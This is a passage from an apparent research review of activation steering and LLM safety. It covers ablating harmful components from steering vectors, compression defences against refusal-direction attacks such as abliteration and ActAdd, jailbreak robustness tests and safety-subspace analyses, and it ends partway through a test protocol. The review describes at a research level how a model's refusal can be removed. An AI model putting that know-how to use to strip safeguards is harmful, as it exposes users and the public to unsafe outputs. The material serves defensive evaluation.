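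The intended effects mostly survived as well. A judge scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour. On average, the treated vectors produced 105% of the original change in this score in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. For positive steering in Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was only about 75%. Li and Kasneci suggest that some values exceed 100% because the harmful and useful parts of the vector partly compete. A simpler possible reason is that the treated vector is rescaled to its original length. If the learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with v, this makes the remaining part 9% longer.

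The method also worked on a conciseness vector, which, like Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector, changes only the form of the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised average attack success by 8.0 points, while the treated one lowered it by 12.3 and shortened answers slightly more. However, constrained ablation does not repair other kinds of damage. The original and treated vectors both lowered Llama's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems by about six points.

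### More than removal

Removing the harmful part of a steering vector should at best restore the model's unsteered level of safety. Both Qwen models ended up safer than that, so removing the harmful part can't fully explain the result.

The safety loss can go below zero, so it rewards making refusal more likely than it was without steering. The method can do this because ablating one direction from the steering vector and restoring its length can add a component the vector didn't have. For example, if v = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, −0.8), their inner product is 3, so ṽ = (5, 0) − (1.8, −2.4) = (3.2, 2.4). Rescaling gives v* = (4, 3), so the second entry has gone from 0 to 3. With a suitable r, the method can rotate v by any angle less than 90°, in any direction.

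The new component cannot be a simple push towards refusal, because reversing the steering would then make attacks more successful. In Qwen2.5-7B, the treated vectors instead lowered attack success by about 15 points on average at strength −1, compared with 9 points at strength 1. The original vectors lowered it by about 8 points at strength −1. Li and Kasneci trained with both positive and negative strengths, so training favored changes that help in either direction, perhaps by disrupting the jailbreaks themselves. It is unknown what those changes do inside the model.

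### The rank test

Li and Kasneci also removed a subspace of two, four or eight dimensions, instead of a single direction, from the power-seeking and conciseness vectors. They tested both vectors in Qwen2.5-7B at strength 1. All figures in the table are changes from the unsteered model. Attack success and false refusals are in percentage points, and the power-seeking effect is on a ten-point scale.

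| Dimensions removed | Power-seeking: attack success | Power-seeking: effect | Power-seeking: false refusals | Conciseness: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 | −11.6 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 | −11.4 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 | −10.3 |

Removing two dimensions from the power-seeking vector gave the lowest attack success but lost more than half of the intended effect. Removing four or eight restored most of it, so the effect did not decline steadily as more dimensions were removed. For the conciseness vector, each increase in dimension slightly reduced the safety gain. Li and Kasneci conclude that removing one dimension gives the best trade-off, and suggest that larger subspaces remove parts of the vector that contribute to the intended behaviour.

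Removing one dimension from the steering vector is enough, and would be even if refusal occupied a hundred dimensions. Suppose v = (3, 4, 12) and we remove the plane of the first two axes, which leaves (0, 0, 12). Removing only the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the same result, because its inner product with v is 5 and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). This works for any subspace. If P projects onto the subspace, removing the subspace from v subtracts Pv. Since Pv is a single vector, ablating its direction from v subtracts the same part.

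Conversely, a larger subspace can copy any one-dimensional ablation if its extra directions are at right angles to v. All four versions of the method can therefore produce the same set of steering vectors, so the differences in the table must come from noise in the tests or from details of training, such as the random starting point and where the optimisation stopped.

Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. For example, the separate attack-by-attack results for the one-dimensional power-seeking vector average −6.1 points rather than −6.8, although the settings appear to be the same. The loss of effect with two dimensions is too large to be noise, but it shows that training reached a different compromise between safety and effect, not that the harmful part of the vector is one-dimensional.

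A better test of dimension would be to learn one subspace and remove it from many steering vectors, since a single direction could not then adapt to each vector. Li and Kasneci ran another experiment that comes close to this. The directions they learned for the three main behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, depending on the pair and the model. They averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that was not used in training. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points, and removing the average direction reduced that increase to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned specifically for that vector instead lowered attack success by 5.5 points.

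One shared direction therefore accounted for more than half of the damage, which is better evidence of a common low-dimensional cause than the rank test. A shared subspace of two or three dimensions might account for more. However, the sycophancy vector is a weak test of whether the intended effect survives removing the shared direction, because the original vector barely changed the model's sycophancy.

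### How far safety and the intended effect separate

Li and Kasneci say that the loss of safety caused by a steering vector can be separated from the vector's intended effect. They tested this on the corrigibility vector in Llama-3.1-8B by removing the limits on the intended effect and on false refusals. The figures are again changes from the unsteered model at strength 1.

| Version | Attack success | Corrigibility score | False refusals |
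|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.80 |
| Both limits | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
| No limit on loss of effect | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Neither limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

With both limits in place, the method removed 17 of the 18 points of added attack success without weakening the intended effect or increasing false refusals. This supports the claim that most of the damage can be separated from the intended effect. Removing the remaining point or two had much larger side effects. Dropping the limit on false refusals improved safety by 1.4 points but raised false refusals by 15 points. Without the limit on loss of effect, the vector made the model score lower on corrigibility than it had without steering. With neither limit, the model refused so many requests that it could hardly show the intended behaviour.

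Attacks on the unsteered Llama model succeeded only 1.5% of the time on average, so this test left little room for safety to improve. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 24.5%, so testing on it would better show how much safety improvement each limit prevents.

In a test on Qwen2.5-14B, the steering effect also dropped sharply when the limit on its loss was loosened. The original power-seeking vector raised attack success by 9.85 points and the power-seeking score by 1.64. With the strictest limit, ε_e = 0.001, attack success fell to 2.74 points below the unsteered level and the vector kept 93% of its effect. Loosening the limit to 0.01 lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points, but the vector kept just 40% of its effect.

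## Compressing the model's own activations as a defence

Constrained ablation protects a model from side effects of a developer's own steering vector, but not from an attacker who downloads the weights and uses the refusal direction on purpose. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) try to make that direction harder to find by compressing the model's activations into fewer dimensions.

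This defence is based on the idea that a wide model has room to represent abstract concepts, such as safety, as directions in its activations. This makes the model easier to steer, for attackers as well as developers. If a compressed model kept the same information in a less linear form, it could still refuse harmful requests, but an attacker would have no single direction to exploit.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

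Random compression loses less than one might expect. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, for any n points in d dimensions and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a map f into roughly (log n)/ε² dimensions, up to a constant factor, such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

The number of dimensions needed does not depend on the original dimension d. It doubles when the number of points is squared and quadruples when the tolerance is halved. Multiplying the points by a suitably scaled random matrix usually keeps the distances between them within the tolerance. With 64 random Gaussian directions, a squared distance typically changes by about 18%, and with 2,048 by about 3%.

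Such a map also nearly preserves inner products. In the version that *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) uses, the error is at most a small fraction of the product of the two vectors' lengths. This matters for transformers because attention uses inner products.

### A random projection and a learned bottleneck

An attention head gives each token a query vector q and a key vector k. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information the head carries between them. In their first design, Teo and colleagues multiply the queries and keys of one head in each layer by a random matrix Φ, which in Llama-2-7B reduces 128 numbers to 64:

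(qΦ)·(kΦ) ≈ q·k

They then fine-tune the model on 256 harmful prompts with refusals, using a loss designed to keep its predictions close to the original model's.

Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads in each layer, and the projection to 64 dimensions changes only one of them. It affects which tokens that head attends to, but not the information the head carries. The residual stream, where an attacker looks for the refusal direction, keeps all 4,096 dimensions.

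The second design, the bottleneck, compresses the residual stream itself, but at only one point:

x′ = σ(xW_down W_up)

W_down reduces the activation from 4,096 numbers to 2,048, W_up expands it back to 4,096, and σ is a nonlinear function. Teo and colleagues insert this step after the first layer and train it on the same refusals and on harmless prompts paired with the original model's answers. One list of settings in their appendix gives 64 dimensions, but the results and discussion use half the model's width.

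Without the nonlinear function σ, the output would lie in a 2,048-dimensional subspace. σ can take the output out of that subspace, and the 31 later layers can write to any of the 4,096 dimensions.

### Results under a steering attack

Teo and colleagues attacked the models with a steering method called ActAdd, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". For each design, they also fine-tuned a control model the same way but without compression. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones. The attack lowers the first figure and raises the second, so a perfect defence would score 100 / 0.

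| Version under attack | Llama-2-7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3 / 100 | 41 / 62 | 11 / 91 |
| Control for the projection | 66 / 91 | 37 / 87 | 14 / 91 |
| Projection | 94 / 63 | 90 / 55 | 89 / 76 |
| Control for the bottleneck | 55 / 99 | 0 / 75 | 8 / 98 |
| Bottleneck | 95 / 30 | 82 / 41 | 23 / 74 |

Fine-tuning alone accounted for more than half of Llama's gain on harmful requests. In Gemma and Qwen it did little or made things worse, so their gains depend on the compression or on how the compression interacts with training. The bottleneck barely helped Qwen against this attack. Against a second attack, which ablates the refusal direction, Qwen refused 65% of harmful requests with the bottleneck and 98% with the projection.

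Some of the false refusals come from the defence itself. With no attack, the projected Llama model refused 28% of harmless requests, compared with 4% for its control and none for the original. The Llama bottleneck model also refused none, which makes its result the best in the study.

The results depended heavily on the choice of head. When Teo and colleagues put the projection in any of seven other heads of Llama, the model refused 55–91% of harmful requests under attack and 86–100% of harmless ones. They compared the heads on the same test prompts as in the main results, so the figures for the chosen head are probably somewhat optimistic.

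Neither design helped against GCG, an attack that optimises the prompt's text instead of steering activations. GCG succeeded 42% of the time against the original Llama model, 43% against the bottleneck model and 53% against the projected model.

### Losses on ordinary tasks

Teo and colleagues also tested the models on writing SQL database queries, summarising conversations and solving the GSM8K arithmetic problems. All three scores are out of 100. The first two measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer, and the third is accuracy.

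| Model | Task | Original | Projection | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | SQL | 14.3 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summarisation | 23.9 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Arithmetic | 24.3 | 1.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | SQL | 96.8 | 82.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | Summarisation | 30.9 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | Arithmetic | 82.0 | 27.7 | 27.8 |

The projected Llama model could hardly do arithmetic, while the bottleneck model's score fell by about three points, roughly as much as with fine-tuning alone. Gemma's arithmetic score likewise fell from 50.6 to 14.8 under the projection, but only to 45.4 under the bottleneck. In Qwen, however, the bottleneck ruined performance on SQL and arithmetic and gave little protection.

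Teo and colleagues suggest that the projection loses a little information in every layer and that the losses compound. Refusals may also account for part of the damage, because the projected model's training data contained only harmful prompts and refusals. But a model that refuses 28% of ordinary requests should keep most of its arithmetic score, unless it refuses arithmetic far more often than other requests.

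### Width and linear separability

Teo and colleagues compared models of different sizes to support the claim that width makes concepts linear. They used prompts about positive and negative emotions because some of the small models had no safety-trained version. In a plot of the last layer's top two principal components, the two groups of prompts formed separate clusters in models more than 3,000 dimensions wide and overlapped in narrower ones. Linear probes were also more accurate in models wider than about 2,000 dimensions.

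The wider models also had more parameters and differed in depth and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width. Two-dimensional plots can also mislead. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in such a plot of the original Gemma model, but a plane separated them once Teo and colleagues added the third component.

Their own test of a narrow model is hard to reconcile with the theory. Qwen2-0.5B is only 896 dimensions wide and separates harmful from harmless prompts less clearly than the larger models do, yet ActAdd cut its refusal rate on harmful requests to 1%. If narrowness protected a model from steering, Qwen2-0.5B should have refused more often than Llama-2-7B, which still refused 3%. Winninger's results for Qwen 3 also conflict with the theory, since ablating a single direction worked best in the smallest model.

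The defended models seem to represent safety less linearly. Probes for harmful prompts became less accurate in the compressed versions of Llama and Gemma. But the drop was slight in Qwen, which the projection protected almost as well as the others, so weaker separability probably doesn't fully explain the protection.

Reducing separability could also be a bad idea in itself. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* argues that models fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages because their representations of harmful and harmless prompts are too close together. A model that cannot easily distinguish the two has to refuse some harmless prompts or answer some harmful ones, and the projected Llama model's false refusals fit that pattern.

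### The complexity argument

Teo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why compression should help. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For N activations xᵢ, it is

R = E[ max over f of (1/N) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random and E is the average over those random labels. Let f be linear, f(x) = w·x, with w no longer than L. Then R is at most L‖X‖/N, where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the activations. If every entry of every activation is an independent standard normal number, ‖X‖ is about √(ND) for activations of width D, and the bound becomes

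R ≲ L√(D/N)

Teo and colleagues infer that a smaller D weakens linear classifiers and so makes an effective steering vector harder to find. The predicted effect is modest, since halving D lowers the bound by 29%. The formula predicts no change for the projection design, which doesn't reduce the width of the residual stream.

The inference has a deeper problem, because the bound also depends on N, the number of prompts. An attacker who collects twice as many prompts also lowers the bound by 29%, but more data should not make the direction harder to find.

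In learning theory, low complexity normally helps whoever is fitting the classifier. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that if a class of functions cannot fit random noise well, its performance on a sample reliably predicts its performance on new data. So a direction that separated the attacker's sample would be more likely to work on new prompts.

A low bound also doesn't rule out a separating direction. Suppose the activations have one dimension, with every harmful prompt at 1 and every harmless prompt at −1. The two groups are perfectly separable, even though the complexity is as low as the formula allows for data of that size. Rademacher complexity measures how well random labels can be fitted on average, but an attacker needs to fit only one particular set of labels.

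*On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves a lower bound of L‖X‖/(√2·N) for the same class, so R always lies between 71% and 100% of the upper bound. R therefore depends on the total size of the activations, and their dimension D matters only if wider activations also have larger norms. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss map approximately preserves norms, so applying one would leave R almost unchanged.

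### Why a random projection keeps the direction

The lemma gives a more direct reason to doubt that random compression hides a refusal direction. A linear map sends the average of a group of activations to the average of the mapped activations. The lemma applies to the harmful and harmless averages as it does to other points, so the map nearly preserves the distance between them. An attacker who computed the difference in means after compression would find a vector of about the same length as before.

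Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, prove a similar result for separability. They define the margin γ of a separating direction as the smallest cosine similarity between that direction and any data point, after flipping the sign of the points in one group. If m points have margin γ, a random Gaussian projection to more than

12 ln(6m/δ) / (3ε² − 2ε³)

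dimensions keeps them separable with a margin of at least γ − 2ε/(1 − ε), with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is useful only while that new margin is positive.

For 200 prompts, 2,048 dimensions and a probability of 95%, this requires an original margin of about 0.35, which is large for real activations. At 64 dimensions the theorem guarantees nothing. It also applies only to random projections of the data, not to learned bottlenecks. So it does not prove that Llama's refusal direction would survive compression, but it contradicts the general idea that compression breaks up a well-separated concept.

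### What may protect the models instead

Training might explain the results if the theory does not. Inserting a random projection or a new bottleneck disrupts a model that already refuses well, so fine-tuning has more to repair than in the control. It may therefore change the weights more and spread refusal across more of the network. This would explain why compression adds so much to fine-tuning even when it leaves the residual stream at full width.

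Results for different bottleneck positions give this account some support. With a 2,048-dimensional bottleneck after the first layer, the Llama model under attack refused 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. With the same bottleneck after the sixteenth layer or later, it refused 45–64% of harmful requests and 96–98% of harmless ones, about the same as with fine-tuning alone. A bottleneck cannot alter the activations before it, so only an early one forces nearly all the layers to adapt.

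Teo and colleagues varied the head, the layer and the weight on the harmless data, but they did not vary the number of dimensions within a given model. The most useful control would be a "bottleneck" with all 4,096 dimensions, trained the same way. If it protected Llama just as well, the defence would not depend on reducing the number of dimensions.

### Attackers who look again

A fair test must let the attacker search for the refusal direction again in the defended model, since fine-tuning may have only moved it. Teo and colleagues probably did this, since they discuss why they could not find a working steering vector in the defended models, but they never explicitly say that they recomputed the direction.

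No independent replication appears to have been published. In the closest later work, *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) recomputed the direction after applying each defence. Truong's method keeps the full width of the model. It edits the matrices that write to the residual stream to replace the refusal signal with random vectors, then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream to compensate.

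The defence gave only partial protection. On a scale where higher means more refusal, Llama-3-8B normally scored 10.0. Ablating the recomputed refusal direction cut this to 5.7 without the defence and to 7.8 with it. Gemma 2 9B fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and to −1.3 with it, but the defence lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 34%. These results suggest that a developer can make a refusal direction less useful to an attacker without compressing anything.

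Both defences are useful only if the attacker cannot get the original weights. Truong therefore recommends applying the edit before a model's first release. Teo and colleagues worked with models that were already public, so an attacker could steer the originals instead of the defended copies.

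## Checking what else the intervention changes

Teo and colleagues found the damage from compression because they tested arithmetic. Side effects closer to the target behaviour are easier to miss. For example, a vector that makes a model refuse fewer harmless questions may also make it easier to jailbreak without affecting its arithmetic.

### Three tests of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes only what the developer meant to change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps related behaviours the developer wants to preserve, such as refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means it keeps those behaviours under attack. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks reviewed in the paper, two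 included a test of control specificity and none included a test of robust specificity.

They applied the tests to steering that reduces false refusals, using five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data included harmful requests with refusals, so that the vectors would leave correct refusals alone. One method, partial orthogonalisation, instead protects correct refusals by subtracting the false-refusal direction's component along the ordinary refusal direction, then ablating what is left.

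The robustness test puts 25 jailbreak texts in front of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless requests only look harmful, and the safety scores are 100 minus the harmfulness score from the Llama Guard 2 classifier.

| Method | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 97 | 55 |
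| Difference in means | 92 | 93 | 27 |
| Linear probe | 94 | 87 | 25 |
| Trained steering vector | 88 | 98 | 36 |
| Rank-one ReFT | 89 | 94 | 32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93 | 94 | 30 |

These methods mostly preserved general abilities too, so a developer who ran only the first two tests would probably approve most of them. Safety under jailbreaks also fell by 5 to 18 points in the other three models.

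Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen2.5-7B's activations along their two main components and found that jailbroken requests lay close to harmless ones. They suggest that a push towards answering harmless requests therefore also affects disguised harmful requests.

The result may simply reflect that jailbroken requests are closer to the model's threshold for refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 0, and that plain harmful requests score 5 while jailbroken ones score 1. If steering lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses the plain requests but lets all the jailbreaks through. Any other way of making the model less ready to refuse, such as retraining it, would do the same. Goyal and Daumé did not compare steering with such alternatives, so the loss may not be specific to steering. They also chose the steering strength using plain requests, so their selection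 process did not penalise settings that helped jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues found that steering with vectors that have no obvious connection to refusal can also make attacks succeed more often, so the robustness test is worth running on any steered model.

### Side effects on other safety behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects more widely. Their benchmark has 18 datasets covering nine safety perspectives: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They used five steering methods, three based on difference in means and two on PCA, to remove refusal or to reduce hallucination or bias. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

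They summarise each intervention with two numbers. Let y be the score on a dataset before steering and y′ the score after it, both between 0 and 1:

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets)

Raising a target score from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half of the remaining gap, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement counts both improvements and losses, and it can hide a serious failure. If one of 16 other datasets drops by 20 points and the rest do not change, entanglement is only 5 points.

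Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. For social behaviours and moral and political judgement, entanglement was above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. So the capability benchmarks that most steering papers rely on measure the area where steering does the least damage.

Removing refusal made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations unnecessarily. Scores fell by up to 76% for social behaviour and up to 26% for commonsense morality. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

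The refusal results come from an attack that removes refusal, and adding refusal might have different side effects. Siu and colleagues did not include adding refusal because applying the refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse everything.

Some side effects are avoidable. By default, Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and strength at which the steered model's predictions on harmless instructions differ too much from the original model's (an average Kullback–Leibler divergence above 0.1). Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering without the filter was just as effective on refusal and kept entanglement near the filtered level.

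The gated method did worse on bias because the gate opened too often. It also failed to prevent side effects from one of the hallucination interventions in Llama, which left the model partly jailbroken and more biased.

### Steering against a plain prompt

A developer could also just ask the model to behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces an evaluation suite that compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with 15 metrics. The task was to work a given concept, one of 500, into answers to ordinary instructions. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted its effect against the average of 11 side effects.

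In both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did without causing larger side effects. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B, each at one fixed strength. In each cell, the first number is for English instructions and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All three scores run from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model. A-PSR learns a direction and a gate that sets the strength for each token.

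| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference in means, the simplest of these methods and the one used in most of the refusal work, had the weakest effect and reduced fluency the most. Its effect carried over fully to the other languages, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, which a developer testing only in English would have missed.

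I would not assume that prompts also outperform steering for safety, because a safety prompt has to work even when the user is trying to defeat it, whereas a user who wants the model to express a concept is cooperating. A safety prompt can also lower a model's performance on ordinary tasks. SafeSteer's safety prefix, applied to every input, cut a vision-language model's score on ordinary visual tasks by two-thirds.

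Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. At least some side effects therefore depend on the vector's direction and are not just damage that any disturbance of the same size would cause.

### Overlapping subspaces

If side effects depend on direction, they may be predictable from the geometry of the activations. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* with five categories of request that models refuse: harmful, deceptive, sexual, copyright-related, and against a platform's policy.

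For each request, they recorded one activation with an instruction to comply and one with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, then subtracted. They centred the differences within each category and kept the top two principal directions, so a plane represents each category. To compare two subspaces of dimension k, they calculate

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ = (1/k)‖B₁ᵀB₂‖²

The columns of B₁ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and the columns of B₂ do the same for the second. ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the θᵢ are the principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and the next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair. For example, the plane of the first two axes and the plane of the first and third axes share one direction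 and are otherwise perpendicular, so the cosines are 1 and 0 and the overlap is 0.5. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.0005.

All five categories involve the same decision between refusing and complying, which could make their planes look similar. Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues therefore removed the two directions that best tracked this decision. The remaining overlap averaged 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B.

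They then ablated each category's plane, this time without first removing the decision directions, and measured the change in the refusal margin, log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY), for all five categories. In Llama, ablating a plane changed the margin by 4.06 on average for its own category and by 3.71 for the others. A change of 4.06 multiplies or divides the odds of refusal by about 58. Ablating random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, depending on the model.

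The effects were also lopsided. The table shows the changes in Gemma 2 9B, eight layers from the output. A negative number means the model became less likely to refuse.

| Plane ablated | Against policy | Deceptive | Harmful | Sexual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −8.2 | −7.8 | −6.7 | −7.8 | −8.7 |
| Deceptive | −7.9 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −7.6 | −7.3 |
| Harmful | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
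| Sexual | +0.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Copyright | +3.4 | +3.1 | +2.9 | +3.2 | +3.8 |

Ablating the against-policy plane lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.7, while ablating the harmful plane lowered the margin for against-policy requests by only 0.2. The overlap between the two planes cannot explain this difference, because it is the same whichever one is ablated. The table also fits poorly with Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that planes closer to the decision directions have larger effects. The smallest angle to the decision directions is 75° for the deceptive plane and 57° for the harmful plane, yet ablating the deceptive plane had a far larger effect. In several of the larger models they tested, planes at larger angles tended to have larger effects.

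Each row of the table is nearly uniform, so the result depends on the plane ablated and hardly at all on the category tested. Ablating the harmful plane did very little, even for harmful requests. I think this looks more like a single decision to refuse, which some of the planes capture and others miss, than like five behaviours interfering with one another. Centring could produce this pattern by removing much of the refusal signal, as it may have done when PCA failed on Llama.

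All these effects are between categories of refusal. A similar experiment on sycophancy compared five subject areas. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether ablating a refusal plane changes sycophancy, although the SteeringSafety results suggest that it could.

They also varied the number of dimensions in Gemma. Ablating one dimension changed the target category's margin by 2.1 and the other categories' margins by 1.2. With two dimensions the changes were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1. The third dimension therefore added side effects without strengthening the intended effect. This is direct evidence that using fewer dimensions can limit side effects, though it comes from one layer of one model.

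### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that no subspace controls safety alone. If one did, a developer could fine-tune a model freely and protect its safety by leaving that subspace unchanged.

They began with the weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's version from the aligned chat model's and applied SVD to the difference. The top k output directions, the columns of U, span the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change Δ that lies in the subspace:

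W = W_aligned + UUᵀΔ

If the subspace were specific to safety, it would preserve much of the effect of harmful training and little of the effect of mathematics training. Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with a subspace of k randomly chosen output directions from the same SVD. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of each full effect remained when they kept half of the directions.

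| Model | Mathematics gain: top directions | Mathematics gain: random choice | Added harmfulness: top directions | Added harmfulness: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |

In every model, the top directions preserved more of both effects than the random choice did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strengthen whatever the model is learning, useful or harmful. The subspace clearly affects more than safety, but it may not affect useful and harmful learning equally. In three of the models, its advantage over the random choice was much larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. This evidence is weak because the mathematics scores have only two decimal places, and rounding could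 move some of the percentages by ten points or more.

They also fine-tuned models on mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and tried to reduce harmfulness by removing the part of the weight change inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. Removing the top directions lowered mathematics scores more than removing random ones, and did not reduce harmfulness any faster.

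A third experiment measured the overlap between the main directions of different weight changes. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with mathematics training than with alignment. This is evidence against a large safety subspace, because alignment and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on safety and might be expected to change the same directions. The experiment could have missed a small subspace, since the main directions of a weight change may mostly reflect things like the format of the answers.

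The activation experiment is less convincing. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations for 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, then compared the subspaces that each set mainly occupied. The subspaces for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace. The researchers conclude that safety is not linearly separable.

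Two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose the harmless activations are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the harmful ones are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both groups span the whole plane, so their subspace overlap is 1, but the sign of the first entry separates them perfectly. Linear probes separate harmful from harmless prompts well on many datasets, including the mostly English prompts that Winninger used.

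The weight results are also compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction can switch refusal on and off. Controlling refusal in a fixed model requires only that later layers respond to the direction. The same direction may also affect other behaviours, and further training may move it. Ponkshe and colleagues describe the refusal direction in their review of earlier work without disputing it, and suggest that high-impact directions could still be useful for controlling activations.

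Their objection therefore applies mainly to defences that try to filter harm out of fine-tuning, and even there it does not rule out every use of a subspace. Zhou and colleagues restored refusal in a fine-tuned Llama model without losing task accuracy, but they did so by adding a safety update rather than trying to separate harmful learning from useful learning.

Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction still worked after harmful fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for other directions or other kinds of training, so a developer who fine-tunes a steered model should run all the safety tests again.

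### A short test protocol

Five checks would catch most of the problems described here.

1. **Compare with random directions.** For ablation, use random subspaces of the same dimension. Since these are a weak control, also ablate directions that the model uses heavily for something else. For addition, shuffle the labels on the contrastive examples before computing the difference in means, as Yang and colleagues do, and rescale the result to the length of the real vector.

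2. **Match the steering strength.** Test each method at several strengths and compare side effects where the intended effects are equal, for example where each method refuses 90% of harmful requests. Otherwise, a method can look precise simply because it is weak.

3. **Hold out some attacks.** Choose the layer and strength using one set of jailbreaks and report results on types that played no part in the choice. Always include the unsteered model's score, since even a large drop in robustness is invisible without it.

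4. **Test harmless borderline requests, from more than one source.** In Llama-3.1-8B, Goyal and Daumé's trained steering vector raised the share of harmless requests answered by 4 points on the benchmark that supplied its training data, and lowered it by 21 points on another.

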